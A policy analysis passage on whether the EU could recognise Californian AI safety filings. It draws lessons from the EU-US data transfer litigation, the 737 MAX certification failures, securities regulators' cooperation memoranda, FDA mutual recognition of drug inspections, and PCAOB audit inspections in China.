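A company could follow every Privacy Shield principle and still lose its right to rely on the arrangement. Likewise, better compliance by AI developers would not save a recognition decision if a court found fault with the foreign legal system itself.

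### The 2023 framework and Latombe

To support the Data Privacy Framework, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which limits the purposes for which intelligence agencies may collect foreigners' communications. A civil liberties officer in the intelligence community first examines a European's complaint. The complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the US Justice Department, not the judiciary, and can issue binding decisions.

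Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorization.

The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. According to eucrim, it held that the review court was institutionally separate from the officer whose decisions it reviewed and that the executive order gave clear guarantees. It also accepted that judicial review after bulk collection could be enough, as Bossi Malafosse explains in *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed*.

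The General Court judged the Commission's decision on the situation in July 2023, when it was adopted. EU Law Analysis (2025) criticized this as a departure from earlier judgments, in which the Court of Justice had considered later developments. The type of case may explain much of the difference. Schrems's cases came from a national court that wanted to know whether it could still rely on a Commission decision, whereas Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul one. EU courts normally judge annulment requests on the facts at the time of adoption. Latombe's defeat therefore gives the Commission little reassurance about what has happened in Washington since July 2023.

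Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he disputes the General Court's findings on how the US appoints and dismisses the review court's judges. He also disputes whether an executive order can properly establish a court, whether bulk collection requires prior authorization, and whether the president may secretly expand the purposes of bulk collection. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, expected a hearing at the end of 2026 at the earliest. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that on 19 November Latombe was still waiting for a ruling.

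### The oversight boards after 2025

The framework also relies on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US watchdog that examines counterterrorism programs and reviews the handling of Europeans' complaints. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that this left one member, Republican Beth Williams, on a board that normally has five and needs three to conduct oversight business.

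The PCLOB's staff still publish reports under a policy that the board adopted in October 2024, when it had enough members to vote. One report, in April 2026, largely praised Section 702 surveillance, and civil liberties groups objected that it reflected the views of a single member. PCLOB's *Events and Press* also records that Williams met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, in July to discuss the board's role in the framework. But the General Court had counted the PCLOB among the safeguards on surveillance, and it is a weaker safeguard without a quorum.

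Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled that they should return to their posts, but an appeals court suspended the order, according to MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025). Their lawyer told the appeals court that Congress meant to keep the board independent of the president, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (November 2026).

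In a separate case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. When the European Commission approved the framework, it had noted that the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. As chair of the EU's data protection board, Talus (2026) wrote to McGrath in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* and asked the Commission to assess the consequences.

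American and European officials responsible for the framework said in November that it remained sound. Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department argued that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that most complaints would be resolved before reaching the agency. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly affected commercial privacy rather than government surveillance, though the Commission was still assessing it.

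Greenstein is right about the FTC's powers, but that does not answer the objection about independence. Verfassungsblog notes that the Court of Justice has required German data protection authorities to be independent of government even when they supervise only private companies. That ruling did not directly concern foreign authorities, but the GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a foreign country has an independent supervisor. Klingvall's distinction doesn't solve the problem either, because the FTC is responsible for the commercial side.

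Schrems's organization, noyb, goes further. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and claims that the framework's entire structure has collapsed. Legally, the framework stays in force until the Commission withdraws its decision or a court annuls it. An IAPP opinion article, *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, disputes the claim that the Supreme Court's reasoning extends to the Data Protection Review Court. *Slaughter* concerned limits that Congress placed on the president, whereas the review court rests on limits the executive placed on itself.

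Verfassungsblog suggests the president could restore the FTC's independence for European data through another executive order. Such an order could bind officials until a president publicly revoked it. But the dismissed PCLOB members say Trump violated the existing order by removing them, so a second one might not reassure European judges. Schrems was preparing a new challenge in August 2026 but had not filed it by 19 November.

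### What companies did when recognition fell

After each annulment, companies that had relied on the Commission's adequacy decision mostly turned to contracts. After *Schrems II*, they also had to assess American surveillance law and add safeguards, such as encryption, where necessary. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) describes the alternatives to an adequacy decision as more costly and less flexible.

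The extra cost is hard to estimate. Greenstein has cited a transatlantic economic relationship worth $9.8 trillion, but that figure includes much business that would continue without the framework. Participation better indicates how companies saw the alternatives. More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield by the time it was struck down, while the current framework had just over 3,700 participants in November 2026. Some companies probably found contracts good enough, or didn't want to depend on another arrangement that a court might invalidate.

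Penalties varied widely. In 2016 Hamburg's data protection authority fined three companies €8,000 to €11,000 each for failing to replace Safe Harbor in time. In 2023 Ireland's authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers after *Schrems II*, although Meta had used standard clauses. The authority also ordered Meta to stop the transfers, but the Commission approved the new framework before the deadline.

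In 2025, the Commission itself had to pay a German citizen €400 because one of its websites had let Facebook receive his IP address in 2022. There was no adequacy decision at the time, and the Commission had no other safeguard. Satish suggests that the case, *Bindl*, could encourage large group actions. If a million people each won the same amount, the total would be €400 million. However, a company with proper contracts would have a much better defense than the Commission had.

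Contracts may not protect companies from every new challenge. According to Mondaq's *Trump v. Slaughter*, Schrems argues that contracts also depend on assumptions about the FTC's independence. Klingvall, however, says that other institutions oversee them. The United Kingdom based its arrangement for transfers to the US on the EU framework, so an annulment in Luxembourg could raise doubts about British transfers too.

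An AI developer would have a simpler fallback, because it could write the European safety documents itself. Past compliance would be a harder problem, because EU courts normally treat an annulled decision as void from the start. A developer that had filed only in California might therefore have missed European duties for years. The Commission would be unlikely to fine a company for relying on its own decision, but it could require the missing documents. A developer would be wise to keep the underlying test results for this reason, even if recognition spared it from submitting them.

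### Does AI safety disclosure raise comparable rights?

The data cases involved government access to people's private communications. A safety framework mainly contains information about a company and its models, so California could read one without learning anything about an ordinary European's private life.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also explicitly protects personal data and requires an independent authority to enforce that protection, but it has no similar provision on AI safety. A court reviewing recognition of AI documents would therefore have less reason to demand essential equivalence, and would probably give the Commission more freedom to accept differences.

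People could still invoke other Charter rights, such as the rights to life and physical integrity, which poor supervision of a dangerous model could threaten. But a claimant would have to show how accepting a less detailed Californian report made serious harm more likely, which is much harder than showing that a foreign agency could read someone's messages.

Incident reports could contain personal data, such as a user's conversation with a chatbot or details that identify victims. Sending such a report to California would raise questions under data protection law. Regulators could avoid many of these questions by removing names and other identifying details before exchanging reports.

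### Who could sue

One of the two main ways to challenge a decision in the EU's courts is to ask the General Court to annul it, as Latombe did. The challenger must act within about two months and show that the decision affects them directly and, for some types of decision, individually. In Latombe's case, the General Court ruled on the substance without deciding whether he could sue, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers*.

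A national court can also refer a question about a decision's validity to the Court of Justice, as happened in both Schrems cases. This can happen years later, when new facts have made the decision look worse. Schrems could start that process by complaining to a national data protection authority. An ordinary European could not easily do the same for frontier AI, because the Commission alone supervises model providers and there would be no national regulator whose refusal to act could be challenged in a national court. Someone harmed by a model might sue its developer and dispute recognition in that case, but that would probably require an accident first.

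Member states and the European Parliament could challenge the decision without showing that it affected them directly. A European developer might also sue if it had to send the AI Office a full model report while its Californian competitors did not. Its commercial interest would be obvious, but it might still struggle to show that the decision affected it directly and individually. Courts seem less likely to strike down recognition of AI documents than a data transfer agreement, because there are fewer ways to challenge it and no close equivalent of the privacy claims.

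A developer that lost recognition could have a stronger claim to be heard. In a related area, the Court of Justice held in February 2026 that companies can directly challenge certain binding decisions of the EU's data protection board. National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026) notes that they previously had to begin in national courts and hope for a referral. The ruling would not automatically apply to AI, but it shows that judges may let a company sue when a decision directly determines its legal position.

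### Could voluntary US commitments support an EU finding?

For most of the time since 2000, the Commission has accepted American data protection based on promises that companies chose to make. The courts struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield because of surveillance and the lack of remedies, so a voluntary scheme is not necessarily too weak for recognition. Only joining was voluntary, however, and once a company had certified itself, the FTC could act if it broke its promises.

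The White House AI accord of September 2026 would not be enough for recognition, because no agency enforces it. Developers' testing agreements with CAISI would not be enough either, because they create no public duty to maintain a safety framework or report incidents.

The US could offer an arrangement closer to those for data transfers. Developers might certify to the Commerce Department that they follow the EU's Code of Practice, and the FTC could take action against any that broke this commitment. The European Commission could then recognize the certified companies without a federal AI statute. However, the FTC's power over deception was designed to protect consumers from misleading claims and might not cover an omission from a confidential model report. The president could also replace FTC commissioners who enforced the commitments too vigorously.

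California offers a firmer basis for recognition, because its attorney general can sue large developers that break their own safety frameworks. Voters elect the attorney general, and the president cannot dismiss them, even after *Slaughter*. Congress could still override the state law, but that would take a public vote and give the Commission time to decide how to treat filings it had already accepted.

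## Whether recognition survives a regulator's failure: aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

Even if politicians and judges leave a recognition decision alone, the home regulator may miss something dangerous, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it, relying heavily on the FAA's work. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The FAA and EASA still rely on each other.

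### How the agreement divides the work

Under global aviation rules, the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft is responsible for certifying the design. Other countries normally validate that decision, though they can refuse or ask for more data, according to Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft*.

The EU and the United States have an aviation safety agreement that divides certification work between their regulators. FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out the detailed rules. Each agency must treat the other's certification as if it had made the finding itself, but each keeps its own standards. When Boeing wants to sell a new aircraft in Europe, the FAA also checks most of the design against the European requirements and sends EASA a statement that the aircraft complies.

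The host's own review depends on how new or risky the design is.

| Procedure | Typical case | What the host agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A minor design change or a repair | Nothing, because the home approval counts automatically |
| Streamlined validation | A routine change that needs a new or revised certificate | Checks that the application is complete and issues its own approval, normally within 15 working days |
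| Technical validation | A new airliner, or a major change with new technology | Examines the new or sensitive features and leaves the rest to the home agency |

A major change gets a technical validation if it uses new technology, uses existing technology in a new way, or needs an exemption from the usual standards. It also gets one if it affects a subject on the host's published list of "Safety Emphasis Items", which include known safety problems and matters that the two agencies interpret differently.

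If Boeing slightly changes a cabin bracket, the FAA can approve the new part without a review by EASA. If Boeing writes software that moves part of the tail in a way no earlier airliner did, EASA can examine the software closely, but someone has to tell EASA that the feature is new.

Even in a technical validation, EASA's engineers need a justification and their managers' approval before they review a test report the FAA has already assessed. The home agency also decides whether a project is routine. If the host agency disagrees, it can mark the decision for a later audit, but it must still process the application under the home agency's classification. Both agencies record the hours they spend on validation because they want to reduce them.

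### Who checked Boeing's work

US law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, and Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people for this. The FAA office that supervised this unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with experts from NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, including the EU's.

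The FAA at first let Boeing's unit approve about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would prove that the aircraft met the rules. The agency handed over more plans as the project went on.

EASA therefore relied on the FAA, which in turn relied on Boeing. This was known, since the current procedures expressly recognize the FAA's system of delegation. The FAA likewise recognizes the European system, which gives approved design organizations a similar role.

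Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work, because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the aircraft best. The review team thought delegation could be safe if the authority stayed closely enough involved. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about one of the MAX's flight-control functions to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

### How the flight-control function passed

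That function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing originally intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably in test flights as it approached a stall.

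Boeing did not update the safety analysis when it changed the software requirements. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the analysis stopped at Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had reasoned that the later changes needed no new analysis because high speed was the critical case.

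Boeing also expected pilots to deal with any false activation. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would notice and respond within four seconds, after about 1.1 degrees of movement. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much. The four-second assumption came from guidance for test pilots, who know that a failure is coming, and the review team found no studies that supported it. Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully correct each activation, so several would be no worse than one.

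MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training requirements had incomplete information about the system.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing's information was scattered across many documents and reached separate groups within the agency. The FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated that responsibility to Boeing's unit. The review team believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

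EASA's own review of the MAX came closer to finding the problem than the outcome suggests. EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing used the analysis internally but did not include it in the formal evidence for certification. Submitting it might not have revealed the problem, though. For the sensors in question, Boeing had analyzed only the combination it considered worst, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. It had not analyzed a single false reading or updated the analysis for the low-speed version of MCAS.

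If the host scales its review to novelty, it may also never look at a feature that neither the manufacturer nor the home agency labels as new. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker already had a version of it. The review team thought Boeing should have clearly highlighted it to the FAA as new, since the MAX version worked quite differently.

A congressional investigation was harsher. The majority staff of the House transportation committee, which Democrats then controlled, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main factors,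 a reference to employees who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. The earlier review had also found signs of undue pressure on those employees. This makes the committee's finding somewhat more credible, because aviation specialists from several countries, who had no part in American party politics, wrote that review.

### What changed after the crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots revised instructions, but it let the MAX keep flying. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. Relying on the FAA did not stop EASA from suspending MAX flights on 12 March, a day before the FAA did.

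EASA then set its own terms for the aircraft's return. In September 2019 its executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament about four conditions he had given the Americans, according to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself and complete its own broader review, investigators had to understand the crashes well enough, and pilots had to receive adequate training. Bloomberg News' *EU pledges in-depth review of Boeing Max before approving return* (2019) reported that the review covered the entire flight-control system, including the displays, alerts and autopilot. Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* called this a break with international convention.

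The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. EASA followed on 27 January 2021, more than 22 months after suspending it. EASA's separate review kept the aircraft out of European service for about ten weeks longer, a modest delay given how much more it examined. EASA also barred airlines from using the autopilot on certain high-precision landing approaches, according to Aviation Today (2021).

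In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical design information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf. Before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. These requirements address several of the failures that allowed MCAS to be certified, though their effect depends on whether the FAA has enough qualified engineers.

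EASA also became more involved in certifying new American aircraft. Ky said the agency would assess safety-critical systems itself, which would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly. He said the Boeing 777X, a large long-haul aircraft, had raised questions about how the two agencies worked together. In February 2026 the training company Sassofia (2026) wrote that EASA was taking a significantly larger role in the 777X's flight controls, avionics and human factors than it might for Canadian or Brazilian aircraft. It is hard to tell how much time this has added, because the program has also had technical delays.

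The written procedures changed less than EASA's conduct. Judging by its date of September 2015, Revision 5 was in force when the FAA certified the MAX. The agencies signed Revision 6 on 22 September 2017, about a year before the first crash, and it took effect six months after signing. It allowed them to accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). The current text is Revision 7, with an amendment that took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

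Revision 7 keeps the goal of reducing the host's involvement, but the agencies can still use their lists of Safety Emphasis Items to choose where to focus. EASA has added an item on system safety requirements to its list for large American aircraft. The FAA has revised its list for European aircraft several times, and the entry for 2022 mentions human factors.

### Failure or adjustment?

Critics of reliance can point out that it spread the FAA's mistake to Europe. Ky acknowledged that the two agencies had been reducing European involvement in projects the FAA had approved. EASA had the expertise to find the flaw in MCAS, but the procedures encouraged it to focus on other things, so its review added little protection beyond the FAA's.

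Defenders can reply that EASA kept the powers it needed once it lost confidence in the FAA. It grounded the aircraft, demanded more evidence and refused to accept the FAA's judgment on the repairs, all without leaving the agreement. Ky warned in September 2019 that the crisis could bring a "very strong change" in relations between the authorities, according to AIN (2019). But the two authorities did not go back to duplicating all of each other's work, which would have required many more engineers on both sides.

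The agreement's defenders are right that EASA's powers let it respond well after the crashes, but the critics are right that those powers did nothing to prevent the 346 deaths. The response also depended on capacities that not every host has. EASA had engineers who could examine a flight-control system themselves, and it could ground the aircraft within two days of the second crash. A host that had cut its own staff because it trusted the home regulator could not have done the same.

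EASA did not need to repeat every American test, though. Most of the MAX's design was sound, and rechecking all of it would have taken time that EASA needed for the few dangerous parts. The host must therefore be able to choose for itself which parts to examine, and must have enough information to choose well.

### The threat to Canadian aircraft

A host can also abuse its control over certification. On 29 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States was "hereby decertifying" Bombardier's Global Express business jets and all other aircraft made in Canada. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump to ‘decertify’ Canadian aircraft amid Gulfstream dispute* (2026) reports that he accused Canada of illegally refusing to certify four models from the American manufacturer Gulfstream. He also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft.

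The announcement alarmed airlines because 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft, including many regional jets, were in service on the US register. Airline officials warned that other countries could copy the tactic and put the whole aviation system at risk. Telegraph India noted that the FAA appeared to have no power to revoke a certificate for economic reasons. A White House official then said any action would apply only to new aircraft, according to Travel Extra's *Donald Trump threatens to ‘decertify’ Canadian-made aircraft*.

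The FAA does not appear to have carried out the threat. On 7 September 2026, after trade talks between the two countries collapsed, Trump threatened to stop sales of Bombardier jets in the United States, according to One News Page's *Trump threatens to stop sale of Canadian Bombardier jets in US* (2026). He would probably not have needed this threat if the January announcement had taken effect. He also claimed that Canada had withheld certification from Gulfstream for ten years to help its Canadian competitor, which The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) judged misleading. It is unclear whether the two governments have since settled the dispute.

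Trump's threat, like the EU's treatment of the Swiss stock exchanges, tied a technical finding to an unrelated demand. But the European Commission could let Swiss recognition expire, while the FAA apparently needs a safety reason to withdraw a certificate, which probably made Trump's threat harder to carry out.

Even with such a restriction, a host can deliberately delay a foreign product by asking more questions, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the questions are genuine. The EU–US procedures reduce this risk by setting deadlines for routine approvals and requiring the host to justify a closer look. For a technical validation, the host must acknowledge the application within 10 working days and request any missing information within 30. How long the rest of the validation takes depends largely on what the host decides to examine.

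### Who would check an AI developer's claims

AI developers mostly assess their own models, as Boeing largely did with MCAS. But Boeing's authorized employees had formal duties to the FAA, and the FAA had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it. The table compares the checks on the MAX with those on a Californian filing that the Commission accepted in place of a European one.

| Who checks | Boeing 737 MAX | Californian AI filing |
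|---|---|---|
| The company | Employees whom Boeing paid and the FAA authorized | The developer's own staff, with outside evaluators if it chooses |
| The home authority | The FAA certified the design before airlines could use it | No official approves the documents, but the attorney general can sue later |
| The host authority | EASA reviewed selected features | The AI Office could review only what the decision left to it |

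If the Commission gave up its own review, it would rely on the company alone. The FAA's oversight of Boeing was inadequate, but it was still far more than California now has for AI. CAISI's voluntary tests don't make up for that lack of oversight, and the outside evaluation that Illinois requires only partly does.

The aviation agreement's scaled review is a useful model for the Commission. The AI Office could accept a company-wide safety framework from California with only a brief check, and look closely at what had changed since the last version. It could also publish a list of subjects that always need a closer look, such as a new kind of safeguard or a capability linked to a recent incident.

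This would save less work on model reports. The agencies treat every new airliner as a project for technical validation, and most new frontier models would need it for the same reason. The AI Office would also have to decide for itself which models counted as new. In aviation the home agency decides this, which is reasonable when it employs engineers who have studied the design. In California the decision would in practice fall to the developer, which would have an interest in describing its model as a routine update.

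A safety analysis can become outdated, as the MCAS analysis did, so the Commission should accept a filing only if it identifies the model version tested and lists later changes. A developer might test a model for dangerous capabilities in March, train it further in April and release it in May. The March results could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the released model can do. Christoph's proposed summary format would provide some of the information needed.

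The Commission would also find it harder than EASA did to notice a mistake and correct it. Airliner crashes are public, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. If a model helps someone break into a company's network, the victim may not know AI was involved. That is another reason for the Commission to keep receiving incident reports directly from developers.

California's recognition of EU compliance would be closer to the aviation model, because the state could rely on the AI Office's review. But the office doesn't certify models before release, and in June 2026 it had about 40 people working on AI safety to cover all the developers that sell in Europe. The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing alone, and they missed the flaw in MCAS.

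## What regulators must know of each other: cooperation agreements and inspections

A host regulator that stops supervising a foreign firm no longer learns about it firsthand. It depends on what the home regulator knows and will share, and on how well that regulator's staff do their work. Regulators usually agree on how to share information in a memorandum of understanding. They have to look at actual inspections to judge each other's staff.

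### What a memorandum contains

Securities regulators have a standard text, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) wrote it partly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and revised it in 2012.

Suppose the SEC suspects that someone in Paris bought shares through a local broker just before a merger became public. The SEC writes to the French regulator, sets out the facts, names the American rules the buyer may have broken, and explains what it needs and why. The French regulator provides what it has on file and obtains the rest, including bank and brokerage records and the name of the account's real owner. It can also question the buyer. If French law allows, an SEC official may attend and suggest questions.

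The SEC may use the answers for the purpose it stated and for closely related enforcement, including public court cases. Any other use needs French consent. The SEC must otherwise keep the material confidential. If someone makes a legally enforceable demand for it, the SEC must warn the French regulator before complying and claim any legal exemption it can. Both regulators normally keep the request itself confidential.

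A regulator can refuse to help if doing so would break its own law, or on grounds of public interest or essential national interest. It can generally also refuse if its own country has already begun prosecuting the same people over the same facts. It must give reasons for refusing, and it can't refuse just because the conduct would be legal at home. This last rule would be valuable for AI, because the Hugging Face breach reportedly fell outside California's disclosure rules. Under a similar agreement, California could not refuse to answer a question from the AI Office on that ground alone.

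Signatories also undertake to make reasonable efforts to share useful information without being asked. This matters because a host often doesn't know enough to ask the right question.

The memorandum is not legally binding, and a signatory can leave on 30 days' notice. Its strength comes largely from the entry test. An applicant sends IOSCO its laws and answers a questionnaire, and a team of specialists checks whether the applicant has the legal powers the memorandum requires. If it doesn't, IOSCO tells the applicant which provisions it can't meet, and the applicant can reapply once its legislature has changed the law. The check covers only legal powers, so a regulator with good laws and poor investigators could still pass.

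In 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced version of its multilateral memorandum of understanding for regulators with stronger powers. According to the *IOSCO EMMOU* page of Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, signatories can also obtain audit working papers and telephone and internet records for each other, and compel people to attend interviews.

### Why recognition requires a supervisory agreement

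IOSCO's memorandum mainly helps regulators investigate suspected breaches. A host that relies on a foreign supervisor needs to hear about trouble sooner, for example when a dealer is running short of capital but has not yet broken any rule. Regulators therefore sign separate supervisory memoranda, which usually provide for routine exchanges of information, prompt notice of serious problems and on-site visits. They typically specify how much warning the host gives before a visit and whether home officials take part.

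The SEC won't allow substituted compliance for security-based swaps without such a memorandum. In the euro area, a memorandum with the French or German securities regulator could not give the SEC all the information it needed about the largest banks, because the European Central Bank supervises them directly. The SEC and the central bank therefore signed their own memorandum in August 2021, covering SEC-registered dealers that the central bank supervises.

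Regulators have good reason to settle these terms before they grant recognition. Until then, the foreign authority and its firms still want recognition from the host, so they are more likely to cooperate. Negotiating the terms can also reveal a secrecy law that would later prevent home officials from answering questions, even if they wanted to. The CFTC gave up some of that advantage by approving its 2013 comparability determinations before signing its supervisory memoranda.

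A host regulator can also rely less on foreign officials by requiring firms to report to it directly, as the CFTC's 2024 capital orders do. The AI Office could likewise take incident reports from developers and ask California officials what they had found.

### How the FDA assessed Europe's medicine inspectors

A memorandum can give a host regulator access to another regulator's inspection reports, but the quality of those reports depends on the inspectors. The EU and the United States faced this problem when they agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories.

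Their first attempt was an annex to the 1998 mutual recognition agreement. Most of that agreement concerns product testing, as Guinea, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, but the medicines annex dealt with the work of government inspectors, who check whether factories follow good manufacturing practice. The annex was "never fully implemented", according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

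In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to make mutual recognition agreements on drug inspections, according to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals. The EU and US amended the annex in 2017. This time each had to establish that the other's inspectors had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect at an equivalent level. The EU assessed only the FDA, while the FDA assessed each member state separately. The agreement later expanded to veterinary medicines, and the table gives EMA's dates for both rounds.

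| Step | Medicines for people | Veterinary medicines |
|---|---|---|
| EU recognizes the FDA | June 2017 | 30 May 2023 |
| FDA recognizes its first member states | 1 November 2017 | 30 May 2023 |
| FDA finishes its assessments | 11 July 2019 | 29 May 2026 |
| EU lets importers rely on American batch tests | 11 July 2019 | 29 May 2026 |

The FDA took five years to assess all 28 countries that were then EU members, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The FDA must have done much of that work before the new annex took effect. Leaving aside the United Kingdom, it recognized seven countries on the first day and 19 by the end of November 2018. It did not recognize Germany until June 2019, and Slovakia was the last.

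The FDA took almost two years longer than planned to finish the veterinary round. It recognized 16 countries at the start, and EMA expected the other 11 assessments to be complete by July 2024, according to the 2023 edition of its *Questions & Answers*.

The FDA recognizes some countries' inspections only in part, with the limits listed in its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. For human medicines, it does not rely on Malta for inspections of sterile drugs or biological products, and it relies on Slovakia only for factories that make certain chemical ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. For every country, recognition covers only routine surveillance inspections, and both sides keep the right to inspect in the other's territory at any time in exceptional cases.

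These limits made the agreement easier to reach, since the FDA did not have to choose between rejecting Slovakia and trusting its inspections of every kind of factory. But the EU would not let importers stop repeating laboratory tests on each batch of American medicine until the FDA had assessed every member state. Ending those tests was one of the main benefits for American exporters, so the condition probably gave the US a reason to finish the assessments. It also meant that an American company selling only in France had to wait for the FDA to assess Slovakia.

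How much work the agreement has saved is less clear. In *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, Belgium's medicines agency (FAGG-AFMPS) expected regulators to avoid duplicate inspections, and American makers of generic drugs welcomed the agreement for the same reason. EMA's own account of the agreement's impact gives no count of inspections avoided.

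Some indirect evidence suggests that the regulators are satisfied. Since October 2025, after a pilot program, European authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections in other parts of the world and postpone their own, deciding case by case according to risk. Regulators probably would not have extended the arrangement this way if the FDA's reports had often disappointed them. Even so, human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma remained outside the agreement in June 2026, almost nine years after it took effect.

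The Commission could copy this gradual approach, but it would have trouble copying the assessment. The FDA could examine how European inspectors worked because they had been visiting factories for years. California has no comparable inspections, so the Commission would have to assess the state largely on its statute and any cases the attorney general brings.

### How American audit inspectors gained access to China

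The medicines agreement worked because both sides wanted it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, had to deal with a government that did not want such an agreement.

The PCAOB inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China kept it from fully inspecting firms on the mainland and in Hong Kong. According to The Accountant, Chinese law required companies to keep records of their Chinese business in the country, and laws on state secrets and national security limited foreigners' access to auditors' papers. Americans could therefore buy shares in a Chinese company whose auditor's work no American official had been able to check.

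Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 18 December 2020. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections of auditors. If the PCAOB made that finding three years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in the companies that used the affected auditors. Congress shortened the period to two years at the end of 2022. The law is blunt, because a Chinese company can lose its New York listing over a decision made in Beijing, but it gave China a strong reason to negotiate.

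The PCAOB made its first negative findings in 2021. In August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three conditions:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese officials.
- Its inspectors see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and can keep what they need.
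- It can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep to these terms. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December, it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, examining eight audit engagements across the two. The PCAOB deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. It also tested whether the authorities would release documents by having them make two transfers, one halfway through and one at the end.

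The PCAOB reported that China met every request on time, and the board withdrew its 2021 findings. Its inspectors had already found many potential deficiencies in the audits, about as many as they usually find on a first visit to a country. This is good evidence that the inspections were real, since a staged exercise would probably have turned up fewer. Eight engagements is a small sample, but the PCAOB learned more by picking the most sensitive cases than it would have by choosing at random.

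The board reassesses China's cooperation every year and can reverse its finding at any time. It has also used its inspection access to punish auditors. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine.

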